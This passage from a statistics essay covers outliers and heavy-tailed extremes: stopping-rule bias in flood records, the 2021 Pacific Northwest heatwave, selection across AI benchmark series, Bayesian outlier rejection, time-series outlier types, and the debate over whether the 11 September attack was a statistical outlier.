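Even a good model overstates the risk if its data end with the event that prompted the analysis. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, measured this bias and tried to remove it. Their example is the river Lune in north-west England, which in December 2015 reached 1,740 cubic metres a second, the highest peak flow on record for any UK river. The estimated return period of such a flow was about 2,600 years based on the annual maxima up to 2014, but about 190 years when the 2015 value was included.

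Barlow and colleagues assume that analysts go on collecting data until a value exceeds some level c, and then stop. The level might be fixed, like the height of a flood wall, or it might be the k-year return level estimated from the data so far. Write f for the probability density of the observations. The usual likelihood of n observations is

L = f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(xₙ)

One option is to use L as it stands, and another is to drop the last term. Barlow and colleagues propose two more. The partial conditional likelihood is

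L / P(X > c)

The last value had to exceed c, or the analysis would not have taken place, so dividing by P(X > c) leaves only the information in how far it went past. The full conditional likelihood also allows for the fact that every earlier value had to stay below c:

L / [P(X > c) × P(X ≤ c)^(n−1)]

For exponential data and a fixed c, three of the four methods have exact formulas for their average error. This error is the same for every return level, because all return levels are proportional to the mean.

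| Return period of c, in observations | Event counted | Event dropped | Partial conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +34% | −16% | −13% |
| 100 | +17% | −5% | −4% |
| 1,000 | +4% | −0.7% | −0.7% |

The bias shrinks as c rises, because a higher c makes the trigger rarer and the record is usually longer by the time it occurs. The full conditional likelihood has no simple formula, but estimates based on it had very little bias in simulations.

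Exponential data are the easy case because the shape of the tail is known. To test a harder case, Barlow and colleagues simulated annual maxima with ξ = 0.2 and a fixed c, and estimated the 200-year level. Counting the event gave estimates that were too high and very variable. Dropping it gave estimates of ξ that were too low, and the fitted distribution sometimes had an upper limit below the dropped value. The full conditional likelihood had the least bias. The partial version was biased downward but varied so much less that its overall error was usually the smallest. However, its confidence intervals were too narrow and often fell entirely below the true value, which may matter more than average error to an agency deciding the height of a wall.

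The bias also depends on the rule. If c is a return level re-estimated after every observation, counting the event causes no bias for exponential data, because the newest value's share of the running total is independent of the total. A value that is large relative to the others therefore doesn't make the total any more likely to be too high. In the heavy-tailed simulations, counting the event under this rule caused a small upward bias, while the other methods had a larger downward bias. The conditional likelihoods still had the smaller overall error, because their estimates varied less.

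On the Lune, the full conditional estimate of the 200-year flow was only slightly above the estimate from the years before 2015. But Barlow and colleagues had to choose c, the flow that would trigger a study, because no agency had specified one. They put it halfway between the 2015 flood and the previous record, from 1995. Moving c across the range between those two floods changed the width of the confidence interval by a factor of 14, so the correction is only as reliable as the guess about what would have prompted the analysis.

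The 1995 flood also illustrates the risk of correcting too eagerly. It exceeded the upper limit of the distribution fitted to earlier years, and including it sharply raised the estimated 200-year flow. An observer at the time could have attributed the increase to bias. Yet the estimate stayed near its new level for the next twenty years, so the earlier estimates had probably been too low.

In *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, Belzile and Davison (2020) applied the full conditional likelihood to the Venezuelan rainfall. They assumed that data collection would have stopped at the first day with more than 282 mm, the largest two-day total previously reported at the airport. They then tested whether at least half of all fifty-year periods could include a day as wet as 15 December 1999. The data did not rule this out under the usual likelihood (p = 0.095, or 0.28 with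 a refinement for small samples), but they did under the conditional likelihood (p = 0.02).

A Bayesian may doubt that any of this is necessary. Barlow and colleagues themselves show that a stopping rule that depends only on the observed data multiplies the likelihood by a constant, so the posterior doesn't depend on the rule. This is compatible with the bias, because the bias is an average over many imaginary histories of one river, while a Bayesian forecast should be right on average over all the rivers possible under the prior.

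A well-founded starting belief corrects much of the bias from counting the event that prompted the analysis. The veteran in the previous section expected one event in fifty years, based on evidence equivalent to 250 years of data. If the first event came in the fifth year, the veteran's estimate would rise from 2% a year to 2.4%, while the simple count would give 20%. Someone with a vague starting belief would end up much closer to the simple count, so they have more reason to use one of the conditional likelihoods.

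### Events beyond the fitted limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke all-time temperature records and caused hundreds of excess deaths, perhaps more than a thousand. Distributions fitted to hot extremes usually have a negative ξ and therefore an upper limit, at μ − τ/ξ in the notation of the first section. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) recounts that two research teams fitted such distributions to station data from before 2021 and found that the limit was below the hottest temperatures of the heatwave, which meant the event was impossible under those fits.

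A temperature limit estimated from a few decades of summers is uncertain, so the probability of exceeding it is exactly zero only if the analyst treats the estimate as exact. If the event exceeded that estimate, counting it forces the limit up to at least the observed temperature, however many cooler summers came before, because any distribution with a lower limit has a likelihood of zero.

In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) included the 2021 heatwave in the data they analysed. Assuming that it belonged to the same population as earlier heatwaves, they estimated that such an event occurs about once in 1,000 years in the present climate and would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. That assumption is hard to check. *Explaining the unexplainable* cites an analysis in which a standard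 test of fit gave p-values generally above 0.2 for data from before 2021, but below 0.05 at many stations once the 2021 temperatures were included, which may mean that the heatwave came from a different distribution.

The test has the same selection problem, though. Researchers ran it because of the heatwave, and adding a value chosen because it is extreme tends to worsen the fit even if the process hasn't changed. Neighbouring stations also recorded the same hot air, so failures at many of them are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) reports that past heatwaves had similar ingredients and that several of these were exceptionally large in the 2021 event, which is consistent with both readings.

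Under Bulletin 17C, the federal guideline for flood analysis in the United States, analysts keep an unusually high flood in the record. They formally test for unusually *low* annual peaks, which can distort the fit at the upper end, and treat those only as values below some level. For a very high flood, they look for evidence of how long the river had gone without one, such as newspaper reports, old high-water marks and flood sediments. If the gauge has run for 40 years but these sources show that the flood was the largest in 150, the analyst enters it as the largest in 150 years, which gives a more realistic count of the years without such a flood.

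Such evidence existed in Venezuela. Belzile and Davison mention reports of floods in February 1951, when a station in the mountains near the airport recorded 529 mm in a day. That site was more exposed to mountain rain, but the reading would have made a return period of 17 million years for 410 mm hard to believe.

### Watching many series at once

People who follow AI watch many benchmarks and many developers, and they pay most attention to whatever surprised them most. Suppose there are 100 independent series of results, and each has a 1% chance in any quarter of a jump of some given size. The chance that at least one of them jumps is

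1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A reader who notices the jump and calculates its probability in that series alone will get 1 in 100. But it was more likely than not that at least one series would have such a jump that quarter.

A jump has to be roughly a 1-in-10,000 event in its own series to be a 1-in-100 event across all 100 series. With an exponential tail, a 1-in-10,000 jump is only twice the size of a 1-in-100 jump, but with a power-law tail and an exponent of 2, it is ten times the size. So if jumps are heavy-tailed, someone who watches many series should expect to see some very large jumps even when the underlying process hasn't changed.

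AI results aren't independent, because developers test the same model on many benchmarks and often adopt the same techniques. If the 100 series behaved like ten independent groups, with the series in each group jumping together, the chance of at least one jump in a quarter would be about 10%. Because of this dependence, simultaneous jumps on ten related benchmarks may be little more evidence than a jump on one.

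Selection distorts the answer most when the question is about something all the series share, such as how often AI capability jumps. A benchmark with twenty quarters of results and a single jump, in the last quarter, suggests on its own a rate of 5% a quarter. If the true rate is 1%, the full set of 100 such benchmarks would have about 20 jumps in 2,000 quarters, which gives roughly the right answer. A Bayesian also needs the other 99 benchmarks, because they are part of the data. Benchmarks without jumps are easy to leave out because people rarely write about progress that went as expected.

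The measured size of the selected jump is probably too large as well. Every score contains some measurement error, and the largest of 100 measured jumps is likely to have an upward error. A retest would on average give a smaller jump, even if most of the original jump was real.

Choosing where to break a trend line because of a jump has the same fault. The more earlier data the analyst discards, the more the same jump steepens the line. In the earlier example, an index rose by 15 points a year until a model landed 5 points above the line. If a new model comes out each quarter, a straight line through the last three years of releases has a slope of 15.7 points a year. If the analyst decides after seeing the jump that a new phase began recently and fits only the last four releases, the slope is 21, and with only the last two it is 35.

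Barlow and colleagues expected a similar bias in estimated trends. On the Lune, the estimated trend rose abruptly after both the 1995 and 2015 floods, though the second rise was small because the record was much longer by then. Few AI indices have such long records. A fairer test of whether AI progress has sped up is to fix the break date at the jump in capability, exclude that jump from the estimate of the new slope, and include every later release, even the disappointing ones.

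## Is an outlier an error, a changed process or the tail at work?

An observation far from a model's prediction may be a measurement error, a sign that the process has changed, or a rare large value from a heavy-tailed process. These explanations lead to different forecasts, but the observation often fits all three about equally well. The forecaster's conclusion then depends mostly on which kinds of large deviation the model allowed for beforehand.

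### Where the model leaves room for surprise

Suppose a forecaster believes that a quantity is near 0, with a spread of 1, and measures it with an instrument whose errors also have a spread of 1. The instrument reads 10. If the belief and the errors both follow normal distributions, the new estimate is 5. This is an odd compromise, because it implies that the quantity is five units from 0 and that the instrument is off by five units, and either was nearly impossible under the model.

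*Bayesian surprise* (2017) considers what happens when one of the two distributions has a heavy tail. Its example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tail is a power law with α = 1. If the errors are Cauchy, the instrument is sometimes wildly wrong, so the forecaster keeps the old belief and the estimate moves only to 0.2. If the belief is Cauchy and the errors are normal, the quantity may well be large but the instrument can't be far off, so the estimate goes to 9.8. Here are the most probable values for several readings:

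| Reading | Both normal | Heavy-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 9.80 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the estimate rises with the reading up to a reading of 2, then falls. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of a company that tests a change to its website. A measured improvement of 2%, with a margin of error of 1%, is good evidence that the change works, but if the company measures 50% with the same margin, somebody has probably set up the test wrongly. Real improvements can be large too, but Cunningham thinks mistakes in running the test have an even heavier tail.

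To see why, suppose the true value is either 0 or 1. With normal errors, a reading of 10 is about 13,000 times as probable if the true value is 1 as if it is 0. With Cauchy errors it is only 1.23 times as probable, and for a reading of 100 the ratio falls to 1.02. An extreme reading with Cauchy errors is therefore weaker evidence about small differences in the true value the further out it is. *Attribution based on tail probabilities* (2018) applies the same reasoning to two populations. A person over seven feet tall is almost certainly male, because heights have a thin tail and men are on average a few inches taller. If heights had a Cauchy tail, a person that tall would be nearly as likely to be a woman as a man.

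In 1961 Bruno de Finetti gave an early example of a Bayesian discounting an outlier. In 1973 Philip Dawid worked out general conditions under which the belief returns to its starting point as the observation moves farther from it, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan extended the theory to samples in which one observation disagrees with the rest. Roughly, when two sources of information conflict, a Bayesian discounts the one with the heavier tail. Errors with an exponential tail are the borderline case. In the example above, they would move the estimate to 1 and leave it there for every larger reading.

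If the belief and the errors are both Cauchy, the forecaster's updated belief has two peaks, at 0.1 and 9.9, one near the original belief and the other near the observation. The average is still 5, but values near 5 are only about a seventh as probable as values near either peak, so a single best estimate would be misleading.

There is a convenient formula for the case where one part is normal and the other has a power-law tail. Cunningham uses a result known as Tweedie's formula, which gives the expected size of the normal part from the distribution of the total. If the normal part has variance σ² and the total x is far out in a tail with exponent α, the expected normal part is about

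σ²(α + 1)/x

With σ = 1, α = 1 and x = 10, this is 0.2, as in the table. The larger the total, the smaller the share a forecaster should attribute to the normal part.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed results of this kind for models with many unknown quantities and found that the theory did not yet cover the complicated models statisticians use in practice. Later work has extended the theory somewhat. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) deals with fitted lines, and Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, deal with models of counts. The results for fitted lines matter most for AI trends. If an analyst fits a trend with heavy-tailed errors, a far-off point affects the line less and less as it moves further away,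 so the analyst has effectively decided in advance that one enormous jump is weak evidence about the slope.

### What one observation can rule out

In the first section, a single value above 10 was enough to overturn a strong preference for a thin tail, and one value can give far stronger evidence than that. Under a standard normal distribution, the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations from the mean is about 1.5 × 10^−23. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with α = 3, the chance of a value more than ten units from the centre is about 0.002. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10^20 in favour of the t distribution. This t distribution has a larger standard deviation than the normal, but the ratio is still about 3 × 10^19 when the two standard deviations are made equal. Even someone who had given the heavy tail a one-in-a-trillion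 chance would have to abandon the normal distribution.

Much milder cases have the same effect. In *Six sigma events*, someone is 99% sure that a quantity is normally distributed and gives a 1% chance to a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance. The two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph. After one value more than six standard deviations above the mean, the odds are 272 to 1 in favour of the t distribution. The Venezuelan rainfall discredited the Gumbel fit in the same way.

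But we can't tell from the observation which explanation is right. Suppose again that values normally scatter around 0 with a spread of 1, and that we observe a value of 10. The table compares four explanations, using invented but plausible numbers. For each, it lists the probability density at 10, then the chance that the next value exceeds 5 if that explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Density at 10 | Next value above 5 |
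|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, no change | 8 × 10^−23 | 0.0000003 |
| Heavy tail (t, three degrees of freedom) | 0.00031 | 0.008 |
| Recording error: 1% chance of any value from −20 to 20 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Changed process: 1% chance of a lasting shift, typically of about 10 | 0.00024 | over 0.999 |

Each of the last three explanations beats the first by a factor of more than 10^18, but none of those three beats another by a factor of more than 1.3. The choice among those three depends on the 1% figures, which have to come from how often instruments have failed and processes have shifted in the past. Someone who believes in dragon kings could add a row for a separate mechanism that produces only giant events, and it would probably fit just as well.

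The next value is far more informative. If it also exceeds 5, it favours a changed process over a heavy tail by about 130 to 1. If it falls back near 0, a lasting shift is extremely unlikely, but a recording error and a heavy tail both remain possible. The two differ mainly in how often moderately large values occur. The t distribution puts about 6% of values more than 3 units from the centre, compared with 1% for the error model, so telling them apart this way could take dozens of observations. Measuring the same thing again is usually quicker, because only a recording error should disappear.

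### The last point in a series

In a time series, the explanations differ in what happens after the outlier. In 1972 A. J. Fox distinguished outliers that affect a single observation from shocks that enter the process and affect later values too. Chen and Liu (1993) use four types in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*. An additive outlier changes only one observation, as a measurement error would. A level shift changes that observation and all later ones by the same amount. A temporary change starts at full size and is then multiplied by a constant factor each period, for which they suggest 0.7. An innovational outlier is a shock whose effect on later values depends on the process's own dynamics.

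The effect of an innovational outlier dies away if the series tends to return to a fixed level, but can leave a permanent step if the series wanders without returning. If random shocks act on the growth rate, one large shock changes the slope. Chen and Liu don't treat a slope change as a separate type, though they say that combinations of their four outlier types can approximate more complicated patterns.

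The first section's example had an index rising by 15 points a year and a model that landed 5 points above the line. With one release a quarter, and ignoring ordinary scatter, the distance above the old line would develop like this:

| Type | At the jump | 3 months later | 6 months later | 9 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement outlier | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
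| Step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slope change (pace doubled four months before the jump) | 5 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 16.3 |

The rows are identical in the first column, and Chen and Liu show that this problem is general. When an outlier is the last observation in a series, the estimated size of its effect is the gap between the observation and the forecast, whichever type of outlier is assumed. They conclude that it is "impossible to empirically distinguish the type" of such an outlier. Claude Mythos Preview's score was the last observation in its series when people began arguing about it.

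How quickly later releases can distinguish a step from a slope change depends on how widely they scatter around the trend. Suppose releases typically miss the trend by 3 points in either direction. If the next one lands exactly where the slope change predicts, it favours the slope change over the step by only about 2 to 1. If the one after that does too, the combined ratio is about 50 to 1. A smaller acceleration takes much longer to detect. If the pace after the step were only 25% faster, it would take about six quarterly releases, or a year and a half, to distinguish this from a pure step at about 50 to 1.

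The jump can also look smaller than it is because it inflates the estimate of the scatter. Suppose nine of ten releases miss the line by about 3 points and the tenth misses it by 15, five times the usual scatter. If an analyst includes the tenth when calculating the standard deviation, the result is 5.5 points, which makes the jump only 2.7 standard deviations. Chen and Liu compare several remedies, including leaving out the point under test and using the median size of the misses, which one large value barely affects. Two neighbouring outliers can also distort each other's estimates, so Chen and Liu's method ends by estimating all the suspected effects together.

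### One large gain or many small ones

A large total, such as a year's progress, raises a similar question. It could come from one enormous gain or from many gains that were each a little above average. The tail of the individual gains largely determines which is more likely. For independent draws from most common heavy-tailed distributions, and for a very large total t,

P(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ > t) ≈ P(largest of the Xᵢ > t)

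If the total is extreme, one term probably supplied nearly all of it. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2018) describes this as one jump producing what would otherwise take many small deviations in the same direction. With a thin tail, the many small deviations are the more likely cause. The earlier instrument reading was a sum of two terms, the quantity and the error. When both distributions were normal, each term supplied 5, and when both were Cauchy, one of them supplied nearly the whole reading.

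In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, the computer scientist Adam Wierman imagines a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many are probably tall, but if they have 1,025,000 Instagram followers between them, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million. Earthquake deaths can be concentrated in the same way. By one count, earthquakes killed about 321,000 people in 2010, 316,000 of them in a single earthquake in Haiti.

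The economist Scott Sumner has argued that extreme events generally have multiple causes. His example was Bob Beamon's long jump of 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics, when Beamon had the strongest tailwind the rules allow, a fast runway and the thin air of Mexico City. Cunningham disagrees, because Beamon's rivals, who included the joint holders of the world record, had the same advantages and came nowhere near that distance. The jump also looks far out of line with the other results, which suggests one large cause. Whatever the cause, it did not start a trend, and the record stood until 1991.

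If the gains are independent and the forecaster knows their distribution exactly, a past total doesn't help predict next year's, whether it came from many small gains or one large one. A large total matters when the average gain is uncertain, because it may mean that the average has risen.

Suppose a process normally gains 3 points a month, with a scatter of 3, and we want to know whether the average has risen to 5. Over a year it gains 60 points instead of the expected 36. That total could come from gaining 5 points every month, or from gaining 3 points in each of eleven months and 27 in the remaining one.

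| Model of the monthly scatter | Twelve months of 5 | Eleven months of 3 and one of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 to 1 for the faster pace | 14 to 1 for the faster pace |
| Heavy-tailed (t, three degrees of freedom) | 28 to 1 for the faster pace | 15 to 1 against it |

Under the normal model, only the total matters, so both years are equally strong evidence of a faster pace. Under the heavy-tailed model, the size of the one large month has almost no effect, and the evidence comes mainly from the other eleven, which are exactly what the old pace would produce. A large gain is therefore weak evidence of a faster pace if gains are heavy-tailed and a single release supplies most of the excess. The evidence is stronger if several releases in a row are above the line, even if none is remarkable alone.

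*The principle of a single big jump* makes the same point about random walks with a steady drift and heavy-tailed steps. When such a walk reaches a very high level, it has usually taken one giant step and otherwise followed its normal path. After the giant step it drifts at the old rate, so the jump changes the level of the path but not its slope.

These results depend on how the terms are related. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies terms that share a background condition and finds that the principle holds in some cases but not others. It clearly fails if all the terms always move together. For instance, if cheaper computing power raised every AI developer's gains at once, a large total could come from many related gains, and that total would be better evidence about the following year than one that came from a single large gain.

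A jump may also take time. Vezzani and colleagues extend the principle to particles that travel at a fixed speed, so longer jumps take longer. A particle found very far from its starting point has usually made one long jump, but that jump may still be under way, in which case the particle will keep moving in the same direction. Similarly, a large gain in capability could be the first part of an unfinished advance. Progress would then look faster for several releases, until the advance ended.

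### How people respond to signs of change

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) describes three experiments on when people react too much or too little to signs of change. It introduces them with two expensive mistakes by companies, one of each kind. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to a manufacturing method based on X-rays, took this for a fundamental shift and redirected large resources to the method, but the shift never came. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market as a result.

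Participants in the experiments saw a series of red and blue balls, drawn at first from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the experiment would switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. Participants knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, and the probability that a switch had happened, given the balls they had seen, depended on both. If the bins have red-to-blue ratios of 60:40 and 40:60 and the chance of a switch is 2%, a blue ball on the first draw implies a 3% probability that the switch has happened. If the ratios are 90:10 and 10:90 and the chance is 20%, it implies a 69% probability.

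In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. After a blue ball, the median Bayesian revision was 23 percentage points in the most precise and unstable condition and 6 points in the noisiest and most stable one. The participants' median revisions were 12 and 2 points. They underreacted in eleven of the twelve conditions, most strongly where the Bayesian revision was largest.

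The second experiment checked whether random error in people's answers could explain this. Massey and Wu chose sequences that gave nearly the same correct answer in different conditions. Three reds followed by three blues, from noisy bins that rarely switch, imply a probability of about 41% that a switch has happened. So does a mixed sequence with only two blues, from more precise bins that switch more often. The 32 participants tended to overestimate the probability in the noisy, stable conditions, where the sequence had to show stronger signs of a switch to give the same correct answer, and to underestimate it in the precise, unstable ones.

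In the third experiment, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once the probability of the blue bin passed one half. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they first predicted blue when that probability averaged 11%, while in the most precise and unstable condition they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have.

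Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect: people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. Massey and Wu build on Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky's distinction between the strength of evidence and its weight. Suppose a coin is biased 70:30 towards either heads or tails. Most people find four heads in five tosses more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 heads in 60, although the first result favours that bias by 13 to 1 and the second by 30 to 1.

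The bins differ from AI progress in two important ways. The participants knew exactly how noisy and how stable their system was, whereas nobody knows this for frontier AI. And no single ball could be extreme, so the experiments don't test how people respond to a huge value from a heavy-tailed process. If system neglect carries over, forecasters will probably overreact to one spectacular release and underreact to a run of releases slightly above the trend line.

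Some of the pattern carries over to forecasts of a numerical series. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, a laboratory study, people overreacted to their forecast errors when the series was relatively stable and underreacted when it was unstable. The mistakes did more harm in the stable series, where the best response to a surprising value is usually to change the forecast very little.

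## Was the attack of 11 September 2001 an outlier?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, 2,749 of them in New York. The RAND-MIPT database lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, and the next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses the smaller attacks to estimate how likely an attack as large as 11 September was.

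A power law fairly often produces a largest value 5.5 times the second largest, so a ratio that large does not by itself make the largest value an outlier. In *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, Pisarenko and Sornette (2011) use the fact that, under a power law, the logarithm of this ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The chance that the ratio exceeds R is therefore R^−α, however many events there are. With α = 1.4, Clauset and Woodard's estimate for terrorism, the chance of a ratio of 5.5 or more is about 9%. If the tail were exponential, the chance with a thousand events would be less than one in a billion.

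The ratio also depends on the dataset. The Global Terrorism Database uses a broader definition of terrorism and includes a massacre of Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994 that killed 1,180 people. In that database, the largest attack killed only 2.3 times as many people as the second largest.

### How Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance

Clauset and Woodard first removed the attack from the data so that it could not influence the curve used to judge it. To choose where the tail begins, they fitted a power law to the attacks above each possible threshold and measured the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The threshold with the smallest gap was 10 deaths, which leaves 994 attacks. The exponent they report, 2.4, is that of the density, so α is 1.4 and the tail has a finite mean but an infinite variance. A test of fit did not reject the power law (p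 = 0.40).

The rest of the calculation fits on one line. The chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is

(2749/10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,600. With 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is about 32%.

This calculation treats the threshold and the exponent as known. To allow for uncertainty in both, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which imitates sampling error by resampling the data. They drew 13,273 attacks at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They refitted the tail to this artificial record and calculated the chance of an attack as large as the one on 11 September. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

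They also tried the log-normal and the stretched exponential, because likelihood tests could not distinguish either from the power law on these data. Both have heavy tails that eventually fall faster than any power law.

| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
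| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, threshold 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

Letting the threshold vary widens the interval considerably. In 15% of the artificial records, the best threshold was 4 or 5 deaths instead of about 10, and α averaged 1.21, which means a much heavier tail. Clauset and Woodard had said they would call the attack statistically unlikely if its probability were below 1%. All four estimates are far above 1%, so they concluded that the attack was not an outlier.

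Removing the attack made little difference to this result. With the attack included, the Hill estimate of α is 1.39 instead of 1.40, and the chance that the next attack in the tail is as large is about 5% higher. This supports the terrorism analyst in Scott Alexander's essay, as long as a single power law describes all the attacks.

Nobody made this estimate before 2001, but Clauset and Woodard came close to reconstructing it using only data up to the end of 1997. For those years, the database covers mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries. They found an even heavier tail, with α about 0.9, and a 48% chance of at least one such attack over the forty years (31–61%). As with the Venezuelan rainfall, the modellers already knew about the event when they chose the model.

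The estimates for particular kinds of attack vary more:

- For attacks in economically developed countries, the chance is 3% with an estimated threshold and 23% with a threshold of 10.
- By weapon, it is 37% for explosives, 14% for fire, 12% for firearms, 2% for chemical and biological weapons and 1% for knives.
- For the database's category of "other or unknown" weapons, which includes 11 September itself, it is 6%, with an interval from 0 to 24%.

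Fitting each weapon separately and combining the results raises the overall chance to 56% (34–84%). The estimates of 48% for international attacks alone and 35% for all attacks can't both be right, since all attacks include international ones. Their intervals overlap, though, and Clauset and Woodard advise caution with subsets. On the Global Terrorism Database, where α was estimated at 1.9 with a threshold of 39 deaths, the overall chance was 53% (12–85%).

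### The forecast for 2012–2021

For the forecast, Clauset and Woodard put the attack back into the data and assumed that the distribution of attack sizes would stay the same. The number of deadly attacks was harder to predict. It had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so they used three scenarios. The table gives the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths in the decade.

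| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ("optimistic") | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters more here than the choice of tail. The statistician George Mohler forecast this number with a model in which the rate drifts but tends to return to an average. His forecast put most of the probability on 1,000 to 3,000 attacks over the decade with ten or more deaths each, which agrees with the middle scenario.

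No single attack from 2012 to 2021 killed as many as 2,749 people. The closest clear case was in June 2014, when Islamic State massacred well over 1,000 Iraqi air force cadets at Camp Speicher. Islamic State may also have killed about 3,000 Yazidis around Sinjar that August, but it did so over many days and in many villages, and most people would call those killings genocide rather than one terrorist attack.

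The decade without such an attack is only weak evidence about the tail. In the middle scenario, the log-normal gave an 81% chance of that outcome and the power law gave 54%, so it was 1.5 times as likely under the log-normal. Attacks were more frequent in the mid-2010s than in 2007, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. In the pessimistic scenario, the outcome would be about 6 times as likely under the log-normal.

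### Is one curve enough?

*The Annals of Applied Statistics* printed the paper with six comments, all under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, and a rejoinder. Reich and Porter (2013) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They replaced the power law with the more flexible generalized Pareto distribution and raised the threshold:

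| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Shape parameter ξ | Chance of an attack this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 9% (3–18%) |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% (0–7%) |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 (0–0.2%) |

Süveges and Davison's fits to the Venezuelan rainfall behaved the same way. Reich and Porter likewise suspect that different processes produce the ordinary events and the extremes, and they doubt that 853 past attacks are comparable to 11 September. In a standard diagnostic plot, a threshold of 10 also appeared too low for their model.

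However, the attacks above 100 deaths don't clearly contradict the power law. With α = 1.4 and 994 attacks in the tail, we should expect about 104 with more than 50 deaths, 40 with more than 100 and 4 with at least 500. Without 11 September, the actual counts are 102, 33 and 1. The tail looks a little thin at the top, but chance could easily produce a shortfall of this size. Omitting the largest event also lowers ξ, as Barlow and colleagues found in their simulations, and the effect is much greater with 33 attacks than with 853.

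Mohler (2013) found a similar thinning among attacks with explosives. The power law fitted the middle of the tail well but overestimated the largest 40 or 50 attacks. Mohler attributes this to the method of choosing the threshold, which measures gaps between cumulative distributions, because these gaps are necessarily tiny at the far end of a long tail. Adding a second, steeper power law above 80 deaths improved the fit somewhat (p = 0.07) and lowered the estimated chance of an explosive attack as large as 11 September from 37% to 4%. Mohler also calculated that, in a record of this length, the single power law gives a 5% chance that the largest attack kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills more than 37,000. Using one curve for every kind of attack is probably wrong if knives and firearms can't kill that many people.

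In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defend the power law partly because it was the only candidate with a published mechanism that could generate terrorist attacks of such sizes, although researchers still disputed which mechanism was right. They also warn that a flexible curve can overfit when a high threshold leaves few events to fit. But they concede that statisticians have no settled way to compare models fitted above different thresholds, because each threshold defines a different sample.

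The 11–35% range in their abstract therefore looks too narrow. It covers the best estimates from their own models, but not those from the models their critics preferred. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap intervals on simulated data whose true probabilities they knew. The 90% intervals for the chance of a catastrophe contained the true value about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

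### Are attacks independent and the process stable?

All of these estimates treat the sizes of attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. White (2013) illustrates the danger of this assumption with the assassination of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864, with no cases to count, would have expected none in the next forty years. Three presidents were killed between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902, counting the previous forty years, would have expected five in the twentieth century, but only one has been killed since 1901.

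Gill (2013) thinks the terrorism data mix several eras. Domestic terrorism declined sharply in Western Europe after groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Baader-Meinhof group ended their campaigns, while in Eastern Europe it was almost unknown before the Soviet Union collapsed. Gill would prefer one model in which the tail depends on the country, period and weapon to separate fits. White also suggests that different processes may produce different types and levels of terrorism, and considers measuring the differences between countries one of the main uses of statistics in studying it. Pooling every country gives a large sample, but the resulting exponent may not describe the risk in any single country.

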